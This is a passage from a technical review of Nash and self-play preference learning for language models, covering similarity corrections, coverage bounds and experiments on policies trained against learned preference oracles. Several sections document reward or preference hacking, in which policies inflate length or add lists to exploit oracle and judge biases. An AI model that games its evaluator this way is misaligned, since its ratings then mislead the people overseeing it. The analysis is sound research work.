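The paper also measures how much a policy's answers to the same prompt overlap in wording, with higher scores meaning more alike. Under plain SPPO on Mistral-7B, the overlap barely changed over three rounds, from 0.751 to 0.758. If near-identical pairs caused a decline that got worse each round, we would expect them to become more common, but the overlap scores give little sign of that. With the usual KL penalty, the overlap fell from 0.747 to 0.691, so the penalty may also reduce the number of near-identical pairs the oracle judges.

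Difficult prompts may also cause weak results. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train policies on the policies' own sampled responses. The hardest quarter of prompts gave smaller gains than an equal number of easier ones. A Tulu model with 8 billion parameters scored 24.23 on AlpacaEval after training on the hardest prompts and 29.53 after training on the easier ones. The scores for the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were nearly equal, at 34.31 and 34.76, so difficult prompts are a less likely explanation for the declines on Llama-3-8B.

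### When a small difference decides

Two solutions to a maths problem can differ by only one digit in the final answer. A text encoder may give them a similarity of 0.99, although only one is correct and nearly everyone would prefer it. If the oracle rightly gives the correct solution a 0.95 probability of being preferred, the correction lowers this to about 0.505 and removes almost all of the signal.

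The correction brings the oracle's margin closer to the true one only if the true margin is less than (1 − S/2) times the oracle's. For a verdict of 0.95 at similarity 0.9, the correction reduces the error if fewer than about 75% of people prefer the winner and increases it if more do. Finding out whether most near-identical pairs meet this condition would take human votes on pairs grouped by similarity. The correction also does not reduce overconfidence on responses that look different but are equally good.

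Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single negation sign can reverse the meaning of an answer, and they limit their claims to general language tasks. They point out that the correction never reverses the oracle's choice, so its worst effect is a weaker update. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-8B scored 76.4% before training, 78.2% after SPPO and 78.9% after S-SPPO. These scores are some evidence that the correction doesn't damage existing skills. But the training prompts were general, so the scores provide little evidence of how well a policy would learn mathematics from pairs that differ in one decisive step.

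### Which game the correction solves

Chen and colleagues prove that their correction preserves the constant-sum property, so the two players' win rates still add up to one. The proof covers the pairwise formula above. Similarity is symmetric, so the correction shrinks both directions of a contest by the same factor and preserves antisymmetry. Their general formula instead averages a response's win rate over all the sampled candidates, then shrinks this average according to the response's average similarity to the others.

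The property fails for the averaged version. Suppose three responses are sampled. A and A′ are near-copies with similarity 0.9, and B has similarity 0.3 to each. The oracle gives B a 0.8 probability of beating either copy and gives each copy a 0.5 probability of beating the other. The results below include each response's tie with itself.

| Response | Oracle's win rate | Pairwise correction | Averaged correction |
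|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| A′ | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In a constant-sum game, the mean win rate of the three responses must be 0.5, because they are playing one another. Under the averaged correction, A loses less from its defeat by B only because it has a near-copy in the sample. A good response with many near-copies would likewise gain less from its victories. The corrected win rate also multiplies two averages that both depend on the policy, so no fixed table of payoffs can produce it. The standard convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply.

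The algorithm that Chen and colleagues actually ran takes a third form, which computes the similarity S between the selected winner and loser and uses it to shrink both of their averaged win rates toward 1/2 by the same factor. The target for each becomes η(1 − S) · (win rate − 1/2), which is plain SPPO with a smaller step size on prompts where the two responses are alike. If S depended only on the prompt, the equilibrium would be the same as the uncorrected oracle's. In practice S varies with the responses drawn, so the algorithm may settle on a different policy, but the lemma doesn't cover this case.

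Even the pairwise correction often leaves the equilibrium unchanged. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu et al., 2025) proves that if one response beats all others, always giving that response remains the only Nash policy under any rescaling of the payoffs that keeps each verdict on the same side of one half. The same reasoning applies when the shrinkage differs from pair to pair, as long as no similarity equals one. So if the oracle wrongly gives one of two near-copies a small edge, and that copy also beats everything else, training on the corrected game still leads, more slowly, to a policy that always gives that copy.

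When preferences form a cycle, the size of the margins affects where training ends up, because it sets the proportions of the Nash mixture. In the earlier example, the oracle wrongly gave C a 0.9 probability of beating A. If A and C have a similarity of 0.9 and B is unlike both, the false margin shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04. The Nash probabilities of A, B and C then change from 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 to 5/12, 2/12 and 5/12, and the true gap falls from 0.167 to 0.117.

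Margins also matter whenever the game includes a KL penalty. With two responses, a reference policy that picks each half the time, and τ = 0.1, a verdict of 0.95 leads to equilibrium odds of about 90 to 1, while the corrected verdict of 0.545 leads to odds of about 1.6 to 1. The correction might therefore help more in a penalised game than in SPPO, which has no such penalty, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested the correction in a penalised game.

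Chen and colleagues apply SPPO's 1/√T guarantee for the average policy to the pairwise game, where it bounds the duality gap under P_c. The earlier analysis's bound on the true gap still includes a 2ε term, where ε is now the largest difference between P_c and P*. A single pair of solutions that differ only by one wrong digit can make ε larger than it was for the uncorrected oracle.

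## Leaving the data the oracle was trained on

Developers can estimate an oracle's average error only on pairs like those in their data. Training then moves probability to responses that are rare in that data. In the earlier example of an oracle that overrates a certain phrase, this shift raised the average error from 0.005 to 0.5.

### How far an average error can grow

Most of the theory assumes that the pairs used to measure the average error ε consist of two independent responses from π_ref. The *coverage coefficient* of a policy π is then

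C(π) = average over y ∼ π of π(y)/π_ref(y) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y).

The coefficient equals 1 when π and π_ref are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1/1,000 has a coefficient of 1,000. The same policy's KL divergence from π_ref is log 1,000, about 6.9.

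*Universal coverage*, C_uni, is the largest coefficient any policy can have. A policy reaches it by always giving the response that the reference policy, π_ref, is least likely to give, so C_uni is one divided by that response's probability under π_ref. It is always at least the number of possible responses, and it equals 10 when π_ref has ten equally likely responses.

These coefficients limit the oracle's error in comparing two policies π and π′. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* proves its bounds with the following argument.

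1. The error in the win rate is at most the average of |P̂(y ≻ y′) − P*(y ≻ y′)| when y comes from π and y′ from π′.
2. This equals an average over pairs from π_ref in which each pair has the weight [π(y)/π_ref(y)] · [π′(y′)/π_ref(y′)].
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of the errors is ε. The two responses are independent, so the mean square of the weights is C(π) · C(π′).

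The result is

| P̂(π ≻ π′) − P*(π ≻ π′) | ≤ ε · √( C(π) · C(π′) ),

the average error times the geometric mean of the two coefficients. In the phrase example, the error affects one pair in 10,000, so about one response in 20,000 contains the phrase. A policy that always uses it, and otherwise writes like the reference policy, has a coefficient of 20,000. Against the reference policy, whose coefficient is 1, the inequality allows an error of 0.005 × √20,000, or about 0.71. The actual error is 0.5, so the inequality is not far off.

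Suppose π is an exact Nash policy of the oracle's game and y is the response that people most often prefer to π. The inequality then bounds the true gap by 2ε · √(C(π) · C(y)), where C(y) is the coefficient of always answering y. Poor coverage can therefore do harm through either coefficient. The policy may consist of rare responses that the oracle overrates, or the oracle may fail to predict that a rare response beats it. Since neither coefficient exceeds C_uni, the gap is at most 2ε · C_uni.

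### Upper and lower bounds

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* applies this reasoning to methods that leave the language model's parameters alone and choose among its samples. Its first algorithm, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses from the reference policy, queries the oracle on every pair, computes an exact Nash policy for the resulting table, and answers with a response drawn from that policy. Its second, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the exact computation with rounds of optimistic self-play on the same table and returns the average policy. If N is at least 4 · log(2/ε) · C_uni, then

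true gap of Best-of-Nash ≤ 3ε · C_uni,

true gap of Nash Mirror Descent ≤ 5ε · C_uni.

The transfer inequality contributes 2ε · C_uni to both bounds. The Best-of-Nash bound has an extra term because the sample may not include the strongest challenger, and the Nash Mirror Descent bound has another 2ε · C_uni because the algorithm stops before solving the game exactly.

The paper also proves a lower bound. When the reference policy gives K responses with equal probability and ε is at most √2/(3K), every algorithm that relies on the oracle has a true gap of at least

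ε · C_uni / (2√2)

for some pair of P̂ and P*. Apart from the constant, this matches the upper bounds.

With ten equally likely responses and an average error of 0.01, the upper bound for Best-of-Nash is 3 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.30, and the lower bound is 0.1/2.83, or about 0.035. The upper bound requires 212 samples, which would almost certainly include all ten responses.

An error on one pair counts in both orders, so in this case it affects 2 of the 100 ordered pairs. If the average error is 0.01, the error on any single pair is at most 0.01 × √50, or about 0.071. By the earlier worst-case bound, the true gap of the oracle's exact Nash policy is at most twice that, or about 0.14.

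The proof of the lower bound uses two possible worlds with the same oracle. According to the oracle, the first response beats each of the others with probability 0.535, and the others all tie. Each world differs from the oracle only on the first response against the second. People prefer the first with probability 0.606 in world A and 0.465 in world B. In world B, the second response therefore narrowly beats the first, and no response beats the second. The oracle is off by 0.071 on that pair in both worlds, which gives an average error of exactly 0.01.

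An algorithm that treats the oracle as correct always gives the first response. Its true gap is zero in world A and 0.071 in world B. The best compromise gives the first response half the time and never gives the second, which leaves a gap of 0.035 in either world. No algorithm using this oracle can do better in both worlds, because it receives the same answers in either one.

### Why the upper bound is empty for long texts

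Suppose a language model writes 50 tokens and has two equally likely choices at each one. The number of possible responses and C_uni are then both 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A duality gap can't exceed 1, so the bound of 3ε · C_uni is useful only if ε is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The guarantee would also require more than 10¹⁵ samples for each prompt. Real models choose from tens of thousands of tokens, some of them extremely unlikely, and often write responses hundreds of tokens long, so their C_uni can be far larger.

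A better proof from the same assumptions wouldn't help much. For 2⁵⁰ equally likely responses, the lower bound reaches 1/6 even when the average error is only 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Developers couldn't achieve an average error small enough to rule out, on its own, a rival that beats the policy 58% of the time.

The average over all policies' worst cases may be too strict a standard, since a trained policy need not go to the extreme. To show how far real policies move, Ye and colleagues cite a training run in which the average ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) rose above e²⁵, about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between Gemma models with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. A KL divergence of D implies a coverage coefficient of at least e^D, so the coefficient here is at least 10¹⁹⁸. Ye and colleagues conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough to learn the best policy, so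 they collect new comparisons during training.

A KL penalty limits the coefficient. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the fixed-point equation never multiplies a reference probability by more than e^(1/τ), however long the text. At τ = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000. At τ = 0.008, the setting Munos and colleagues used, it is about 10⁵⁴, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

None of this shows that oracles fail so badly on long texts, because the coefficients compare the probabilities of exact strings and leave out everything an oracle learns from similar ones. *Beyond Pessimism* accounts for this learning. It measures how much two preference functions that the oracle's architecture could represent can differ on a new pair, relative to their average difference on the data.

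Suppose the only unknown is the strength of a preference for longer answers, and the effect is proportional to the difference in length. If the pairs in the data typically differ by 100 words, the error on a pair that differs by 300 words is three times the average error. This holds even if the data contain no such pair, in which case the ordinary coefficient is infinite. But if the architecture can also represent a preference that stops growing beyond the longest answer in the data, two functions can match on all the data and differ on longer answers, so the new measure is infinite too. Neural networks can represent both kinds of preference, and nobody knows how to compute the measure for a real preference model. The large probability ratios that Ye and colleagues report suggest that the oracle's errors could be large, but they don't show how large the errors are.

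### Choosing among 64 samples

The experiments in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* stay much closer to the reference policy. They used 100 prompts from each of three datasets and drew 64 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared the chosen response with a reference answer from the dataset, in both orders. The table gives win rates in per cent, with a draw counted as half a win. The last column shows results for a simpler rule, which picks the response with the highest average win rate against the other samples.

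| Dataset | Single sample | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 | 45.7 |

All three rules do much better than a single sample, and with 100 prompts the differences between them are probably mostly noise. The rules often make the same choice. In 73.8% of the sets of 64 samples that the paper checked, the response with the highest average also beat every other response under the oracle, so the Nash policy always chose it.

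On summaries, PairRM led to win rates similar to those of a preference model 20 times larger. One reason may be that a rule that picks from N samples can't give any response more than N times its reference probability. The coverage coefficient of the resulting policy is therefore at most 64, and the oracle's error in comparing that policy with the reference policy is at most 8ε. This shift is far smaller than those Ye and colleagues describe. It may also help explain why PairRM works well here even though SPPO's results fell when Tang and colleagues trained against the same oracle for nine rounds. No experiment has compared the two directly.

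These results don't test the bounds. With ε = 0.01, a sample of 64 satisfies the theorem's condition only if there are at most three possible responses. The experiments also measure win rates against one fixed answer per prompt, whereas the duality gap depends on the strongest challenger.

### Why scalar rewards need less coverage

The same problem is easier when each response has a true score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how to pick a good response from the reference policy's samples with a learned reward model whose root-mean-square error is ε. They measure how far the result falls short of a chosen target policy in true reward. No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below

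¼ · ε · √C(target)

for coefficients of 16 or more, and one of their algorithms comes within a constant factor of this.

Rewards and win rates have different units, so we can compare the growth rates but not the constants. If the relevant coefficient grows 100-fold, the unavoidable loss grows 10-fold with scalar rewards and 100-fold with general preferences. The average error usually shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so to make up for a 10-fold larger coefficient, a developer would need 10 times as many comparisons with scalar rewards and 100 times as many with general preferences.

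The square root appears because a scalar model's error is tied to a single response, and every pair containing that response helps to estimate its score. A pairwise model without any shared structure can learn about a pair only from comparisons of that pair. If two responses each have a reference probability of 1/1,000, a random draw produces them in a given order only once in a million times. The pairwise error therefore grows linearly when both responses are rare, but only with the square root of the rare response's coefficient when the other response is common.

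The scalar bound also depends only on the target's coverage, while the pairwise bound depends on the coverage of the worst possible policy. But a scalar algorithm gets this benefit only if it discounts high scores on rare responses. Ordinary best-of-N sampling, which returns the response with the highest learned reward, does not discount them. Its guarantee contains a term √N · ε that grows with the number of samples, and Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can grow this way. Even with the best choice of N, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), which is larger than ε when ε is small.

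*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) finds the same division among training methods. Its method, which uses a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee for DPO depends on how well the data cover the policy that training produces, and that coverage may be poor.

Both scalar guarantees assume that a true reward exists, so the comparison doesn't justify using scalar rewards for preferences they can't represent, such as the three-rater loop.

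### Every challenger counts

Showing that a policy is a Nash policy requires knowing how every possible challenger fares against it, including challengers that the policy never produces and the data doesn't contain. Information about the policy and a particular target is enough to show that the policy is about as good as that target.

Under the corresponding requirement on the data, called *unilateral coverage*, the data must cover contests in which one player follows the Nash policy and the other follows any policy. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) describes this as a cross in the payoff table, formed by the row and column that meet at the equilibrium. If there are ten responses and the Nash policy always gives the same one, the cross contains 9 of the 45 pairs, and the other 36 don't matter for checking that response.

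The requirement comes from research on Markov games, in which play continues over several steps. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) proves that unilateral coverage is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary for learning an equilibrium from a fixed dataset. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022) proves that covering only the equilibrium policies is not enough, by constructing two games that fit the same data but have different solutions. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) describes unilateral coverage as stronger than covering only the equilibrium policies but weaker than covering every pair.

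Preference games are a special case because antisymmetry rules out many payoff tables, so covering the target could in principle have been enough. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that it isn't, using an example with four responses. The data contain a, b and c but never d, and people are evenly split on every pair among a, b and c. The example has two possible worlds.

| Probability that people prefer d to | World 1 | World 2 |
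|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

Always answering a is a Nash policy in world 1, and always answering b is a Nash policy in world 2. If a and b each make up 40% of the data, each policy has a coverage coefficient of only 2.5. But the data look the same in both worlds, so an algorithm can't determine from them which answer is safe. If it chooses a in world 2, d beats a every time.

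By the theorem, every algorithm has an expected gap of at least 1/16 in one of the worlds, in the units used here, however many comparisons it has. For this table, a direct calculation gives 1/4. The best compromise answers b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each, and in either world some response beats it with probability 0.625. This can happen even when the oracle matches P* perfectly on a, b and c, so that its average error on the training distribution is zero.

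Work on games learned from human feedback has adopted the same condition. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls coverage of a single policy too weak and coverage of all pairs impractical. It proves that unilateral coverage is enough. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to data that someone has partly corrupted.

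For language models, though, unilateral coverage is hardly easier to satisfy than universal coverage. When both responses in each comparison come from the same distribution, every challenger has to appear in that distribution with reasonable probability. *REBEL* (2024) points out that the unilateral coefficient then lies between universal coverage and its square, and conjectures that this is a consequence of allowing general preferences. The coefficient in Ye and colleagues' guarantee for fixed datasets also takes the maximum over all opponents.

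A KL penalty makes learning faster, but the guarantee still requires unilateral coverage. *Beyond Pessimism* proves that simply fitting the oracle and solving the resulting penalised game gives a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Earlier guarantees shrank only as 1/√n. The faster rate fits the earlier calculation that the gap of the penalised game is at most ε²/τ, because the squared error shrinks as 1/n.

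*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* notes that unilateral coverage is necessary only in the worst case. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that its self-play method has a small gap if, for every policy, the data cover a challenger nearly as strong as the strongest one. Suppose the strongest challenger to a policy is an oddly worded answer that wins 60% of the time, and a common paraphrase of it wins 58%. Leaving the odd version out of the analysis understates the gap by only 0.04. The data also don't need to cover gibberish as a challenger, because people would never prefer it, but a solver still has to avoid choosing gibberish that the oracle overrates.

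This weaker condition seems much more plausible for ordinary questions, where most good answers resemble other good answers. It fails when the best reply is a kind the reference policy almost never writes, as with d in the four-response example. A method that considers only well-covered challengers would then compute a small gap for a policy, even though people would readily choose d over that policy's responses. Comparisons among existing responses can't reveal this because they don't include d.

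## What trained policies show

Where coverage is poor, a policy's win rate can rise under the oracle without rising among people, which is known as *preference hacking*. To test for this, researchers train a policy against one preference model, the oracle, then use a different language model, the *judge*, to compare its responses with those of other policies. If the policy's win rate keeps rising under the oracle but falls under the judge, the policy has probably learned to exploit the oracle's errors.

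### The first Nash-learning experiments under a second referee

Munos and colleagues ran this kind of test on summaries of online posts. They started all their policies from the same fine-tuned T5 model and trained them for 10,000 steps. For Nash-MD, they varied the reference policy's weight in the opponent mixture. A weight of 0% is self-play, and a weight of 100% trains a best response to the fixed reference policy. They also trained a standard RLHF policy against a separate Bradley–Terry reward model.

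The table gives each policy's percentage win rate against the RLHF policy. The training oracle had 3 billion parameters, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2 Large.

| Weight on the reference policy | Training oracle | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| 12.5% | 76.9 | 59.8 |
| 25% | 75.2 | 51.9 |
| 37.5% | 74.4 | 56.1 |
| 50% | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| 62.5% | 45.0 | 43.6 |
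| 75% | 34.0 | 28.4 |
| 100% (best response) | 16.7 | 14.8 |

The broad order held under the larger judge. Under both judges, the best response came last and the policy with a 12.5% weight came first, and none of the other 13 policies in the comparison beat it. But most of the lead over RLHF disappeared under the larger judge. Self-play went from winning three in four comparisons with RLHF to roughly tying, a drop far larger than the sampling error of about three points.

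A likely reason is that the game-trained policies had learned their own oracle's preferences, while the RLHF policy had been trained against a different reward model. Part of the drop may instead come from the KL penalty (τ = 0.008), which the oracle's figures include. If the RLHF policy had moved 10 units of KL further from the reference than the self-play policy, the penalty would explain 8 of the 25 points.

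The same comparisons give a lower bound on each policy's duality gap, since the best possible opponent does at least as well as the best of the 14. The self-play policy's strongest opponent beat it 54.7% of the time in the oracle's penalised game, which implies a gap of at least 0.09, and 59.2% of the time under PaLM 2, which implies a gap of at least 0.18. The policy therefore looked closer to equilibrium in the game it had trained on.

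The best-response policy scored 93.3% against the reference policy, the exact objective it was trained to maximise, while every other trained policy scored between 96.5% and 98.6%. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have engaged in preference hacking by overfitting to its fixed opponent. The result fits this explanation poorly, because a policy that exploits the oracle should at least score well under it. The lower score looks more like failed optimisation. Once a policy beats a weak opponent almost every time, nearly all its responses earn similar win rates, so it has little left to learn from.

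The judge also wasn't fully independent of the oracle. It received the exact question that had been used to turn a language model into the initial oracle, though the oracle was then trained on human comparisons. The results include win rates but not summary lengths, so they can't show whether the judge and the oracle simply shared a bias toward longer summaries.

### Longer answers and more lists

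Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, examined what the policies wrote as well as how often they won. In the first task, summarisation, the policy had 770 million parameters and the oracle had 3 billion. In the second, helpfulness, the policy writes an assistant's next turn in a dialogue, and both models had 8 billion.

They compared five methods:

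- Nash-EMA plays against an average of its past versions, with a fixed oracle.
- REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, maximises a fixed scalar reward with a KL penalty.
- DPO learns directly from the recorded comparisons.
- P3O keeps training the preference model alongside the policy, so that it lowers the policy's win rate while staying close to its original predictions on familiar pairs.
- PRPO does the same as P3O with a scalar reward model.

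P3O and PRPO use *pessimism*, which means they optimise against the least favourable preferences that the data still allow. Like Nash-EMA, P3O plays against an average of its past versions, so the two differ mainly in the preference model used to compare responses during training, rather than in the solver. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged each policy's responses against the reference policy's, with each pair shown in both orders.

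On summarisation, every method improved steadily as measured by the model it trained against, and REINFORCE scored higher than the pessimistic methods. The order reversed when Gemini judged the outputs. P3O and PRPO reached the highest win rates and kept them, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA levelled off lower, and DPO got substantially worse with long training. When Gupta and colleagues weakened REINFORCE's KL penalty to 0.01 or 0.001, its win rate stayed close to 100% under the reward model but kept falling under Gemini. This is the study's clearest sign of overoptimisation, although it comes from a scalar reward, not a preference game.

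DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA produced summaries clearly longer than those in the data, while P3O and PRPO produced summaries of about the same average length as the ones people had preferred. However, the instructions for the judge, Gemini, described it as a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries", and the human voters behind the oracle had no such instruction. Some of the disagreement between oracle and judge therefore comes from that instruction.

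On helpfulness, responses from REINFORCE and Nash-EMA were 40 to 50% longer than those from the pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly all its responses as lists and Nash-EMA more than half, while P3O and PRPO stayed closer to the share of lists in the data. This time Gemini judged only which response was more helpful, and it preferred Nash-EMA to both pessimistic methods in direct comparisons. Gupta and colleagues then changed the instructions to favour helpful responses that were "not overly verbose". With the same responses and the same judge, the ranking reversed, and P3O and PRPO did far better against Nash-EMA.

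Gemini's preferences probably influenced the policies too, because Gupta and colleagues chose the settings that gave each method its best score under Gemini. On summarisation, where the judge favoured short texts, REINFORCE did best with a KL penalty of 0.1. On helpfulness, they chose penalties of 0.001 or less for both REINFORCE and Nash-EMA. They acknowledge that policies trained with weak penalties did well under Gemini despite writing much longer responses with many more lists. A judge that favoured concision might have led them to select stronger penalties and shorter answers, so the 40 to 50% partly reflects how they tuned the baselines.

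The experiment also leaves out Nash-MD, the strongest game solver in the earlier summarisation work. With a weight of 12.5%, it beat the four Nash-EMA variants between 55% and 73% of the time, as judged by PaLM 2. Nash-MD would use the same biased oracle, but its opponent includes the reference policy, and nobody has measured how much longer its answers would get in Gupta and colleagues' set-up.

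### Close to the reference and still too long

Gupta and colleagues report that on summarisation, REINFORCE inflated the length of its summaries while P3O and PRPO did not, even though REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. The evidence is less certain because, according to a figure caption in the same paper, the pessimistic methods had the lower KL divergence. The finding is still plausible, since a policy can change the length of its summaries with only a small change in KL divergence.

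If 10% of the reference policy's summaries are long, a policy that writes only long summaries, and otherwise copies the reference policy, has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. Better wording can produce a much larger divergence. If a policy writes 30-token summaries whose tokens are each, on average, 1.65 times as likely as under the reference policy, the divergence is 30 × log 1.65, or about 15. The KL penalty increases with how unusual a text is under the reference policy, whether or not the change is an improvement.

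A moderate KL penalty can still let training strongly amplify a habit that the reference policy already has. If the reward model scores long summaries 0.5 higher, it predicts that people prefer them 62% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, the best policy then makes 94% of its summaries long, at a KL divergence of about 2 from the reference policy.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that, for DPO and similar methods, a small divergence from the initial model isn't enough to prevent reward hacking when the data cover some responses poorly. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found high-quality policies with a large KL divergence from the reference model by training on a pessimistic reward without a KL penalty. Training on the ordinary reward model without that penalty led to hacking.

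The penalty can still help a little. Zhang and colleagues removed it from INPO, where it had pulled the policy's log-probabilities a third of the way back towards the reference in every round. After three rounds, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 41.6 without the penalty and 42.6 with it. With a Bradley–Terry reward model as the oracle, the score was 35.4 without the penalty and 37.6 with it. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, so these small differences measure the penalty's effect on that model's judgments, which may not match its effect on hacking.

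### Response length round by round

Few papers on game-based training report how response length changes during training. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detail. Its method, DNO, aims at the Nash policy of a general preference function, and the practical version resembles iterative DPO. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote five responses per prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo rated them alongside its own response. The policy then trained on pairs in which one response scored clearly higher than the other.

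| Average response length in words | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | 162 | 671 | 361 |
| DNO, training only on pairs that GPT-4-Turbo's own answer won | 162 | 359 | 256 |

The responses became four times as long in one round and then shrank by almost half. Rosset and colleagues interpret the spike as wasted effort on a spurious signal and say they would like to control it better. A constant bias toward length would push the same way every round, so it can't explain the fall. GPT-4-Turbo's scoring instructions listed conciseness among the criteria, and it may have given lower scores to answers that were too long. In Tang and colleagues' nine-round SPPO run with PairRM, by contrast, answers nearly doubled in length.

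A longer run with ten times as many prompts shows how much of the apparent progress came from longer responses. Both win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2.0.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 1,174 | 2,795 | 2,782 | 2,539 | 3,033 | 2,856 | 2,683 |
| Raw win rate (%) | 7.0 | 10.7 | 16.9 | 26.7 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 34.4 |
| Length-corrected win rate (%) | 10.8 | 9.0 | 14.6 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 32.1 | 33.1 |
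| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 6.88 | 6.53 | 7.42 | 7.21 | 7.24 | 6.75 | 6.97 |

In the first round, the raw win rate rose while the length-corrected win rate fell, so the early gain probably came entirely from longer responses. Over the next five rounds, the corrected win rate more than tripled with little change in length, so the policy must have learned something else that improved the judge's ratings. The MT-Bench results are less encouraging. The score peaked after round 2 and ended only slightly above where it started, though the test is noisy because it has only 80 questions.

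DNO also reuses old data. Up to 30% of the training pairs in a round can come from the previous round and 15% from the one before that. This helps the model retain what it learned earlier, but Rosset and colleagues warn that annotation errors also carry forward, and that the only way to fix them is to return to the round that introduced them.

Zhang and colleagues give length-corrected win rates for INPO but no response lengths by round. Growth in length isn't specific to game-theoretic training. *AIPO* (2024) reports that length exploitation severely harms performance in iterative preference training generally, and proposes changing the training loss to reduce this exploitation.

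### Tests with an answer key

Some benchmarks don't need a judge, because each question has a correct answer or a program can check the response. They don't measure preferences directly, but a policy can't improve its score just by producing responses that a language model rates highly.

INPO did well on such tests when it started from a model without earlier preference training. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems rose from 73.4% to 80.8%, and the average over six benchmarks rose from 55.5 to 60.0. The results were more mixed when Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through RLHF. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 24.8 to 41.8, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions, fell from 47.6 to 42.6. The six-benchmark average barely changed. SPPO and iterative DPO lost about as much on IFEval,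 so the drop isn't specific to INPO.

DNO had similarly mixed results. In the three-round run, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, while its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 48.9% to 60.6%.

A policy that trains mostly on chat prompts may lose skills that those prompts don't exercise, so these declines need not be preference hacking. But a higher win rate under GPT-4 Turbo came with worse performance on explicit instructions, which most users would presumably mind.

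### When the judge shares the oracle's bias

A judge reveals only the oracle errors that it doesn't share. Suppose a policy's true win rate against the reference policy is w. The oracle estimates it as w + s + o and the judge as w + s + j, where s is their shared bias and o and j are their separate errors. The shared bias cancels in the difference between the two estimates, which is o − j.

For example, suppose people are indifferent between a list and a paragraph, but the oracle gives the list a win rate of 0.70 and the judge gives it 0.65. A policy that learns to write lists instead of paragraphs appears to have made a real gain of 0.15, with only 0.05 of overoptimisation, even though people like its answers no more than before.

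DNO is an extreme case because GPT-4-Turbo rated the training responses, judged AlpacaEval and wrote the answers that the policy had to beat there. Anything GPT-4-Turbo overvalues would raise the score in both training and testing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how policies that learn from AI judges can inherit the judges' blind spots, and how repeated adaptation between policy and evaluator may make these blind spots more stable.

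Using several judges helps if their errors differ. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* trains with a Skywork reward model, evaluates with two GPT-4 models, and reports the variation across three training runs. But two models from the same developer may favor similar responses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The length-corrected win rate addresses the known bias towards longer answers by estimating how often a policy would win if both answers were equally long. Rosset and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.98 between these scores and Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on human votes, compared with 0.93 for the raw scores. But the correction doesn't remove a bias towards lists, and it may remove real gains when an answer is longer because it is more complete.

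In one of the examples hand-picked by Gupta and colleagues, a woman writes that she had a baby a year ago and that her pelvis and knees now hurt whenever she runs. Nash-EMA's summary is 61 words long and asks for advice in four different ways. P3O's is 22 words long but leaves out the baby, which a doctor or physiotherapist would want to know about. Readers could reasonably prefer either one. In the helpfulness experiment, responses were limited to 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words, so even the "verbose" answers were short for a chatbot.

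The same question applies to lists, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people often like them too. Human votes on Nash-EMA's responses, or on the same content rewritten as paragraphs, would show whether its lists were a mistake. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Munos and colleagues collected human votes on their trained policies, so their studies don't show how people would have ranked the methods.

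### A test with a known true preference

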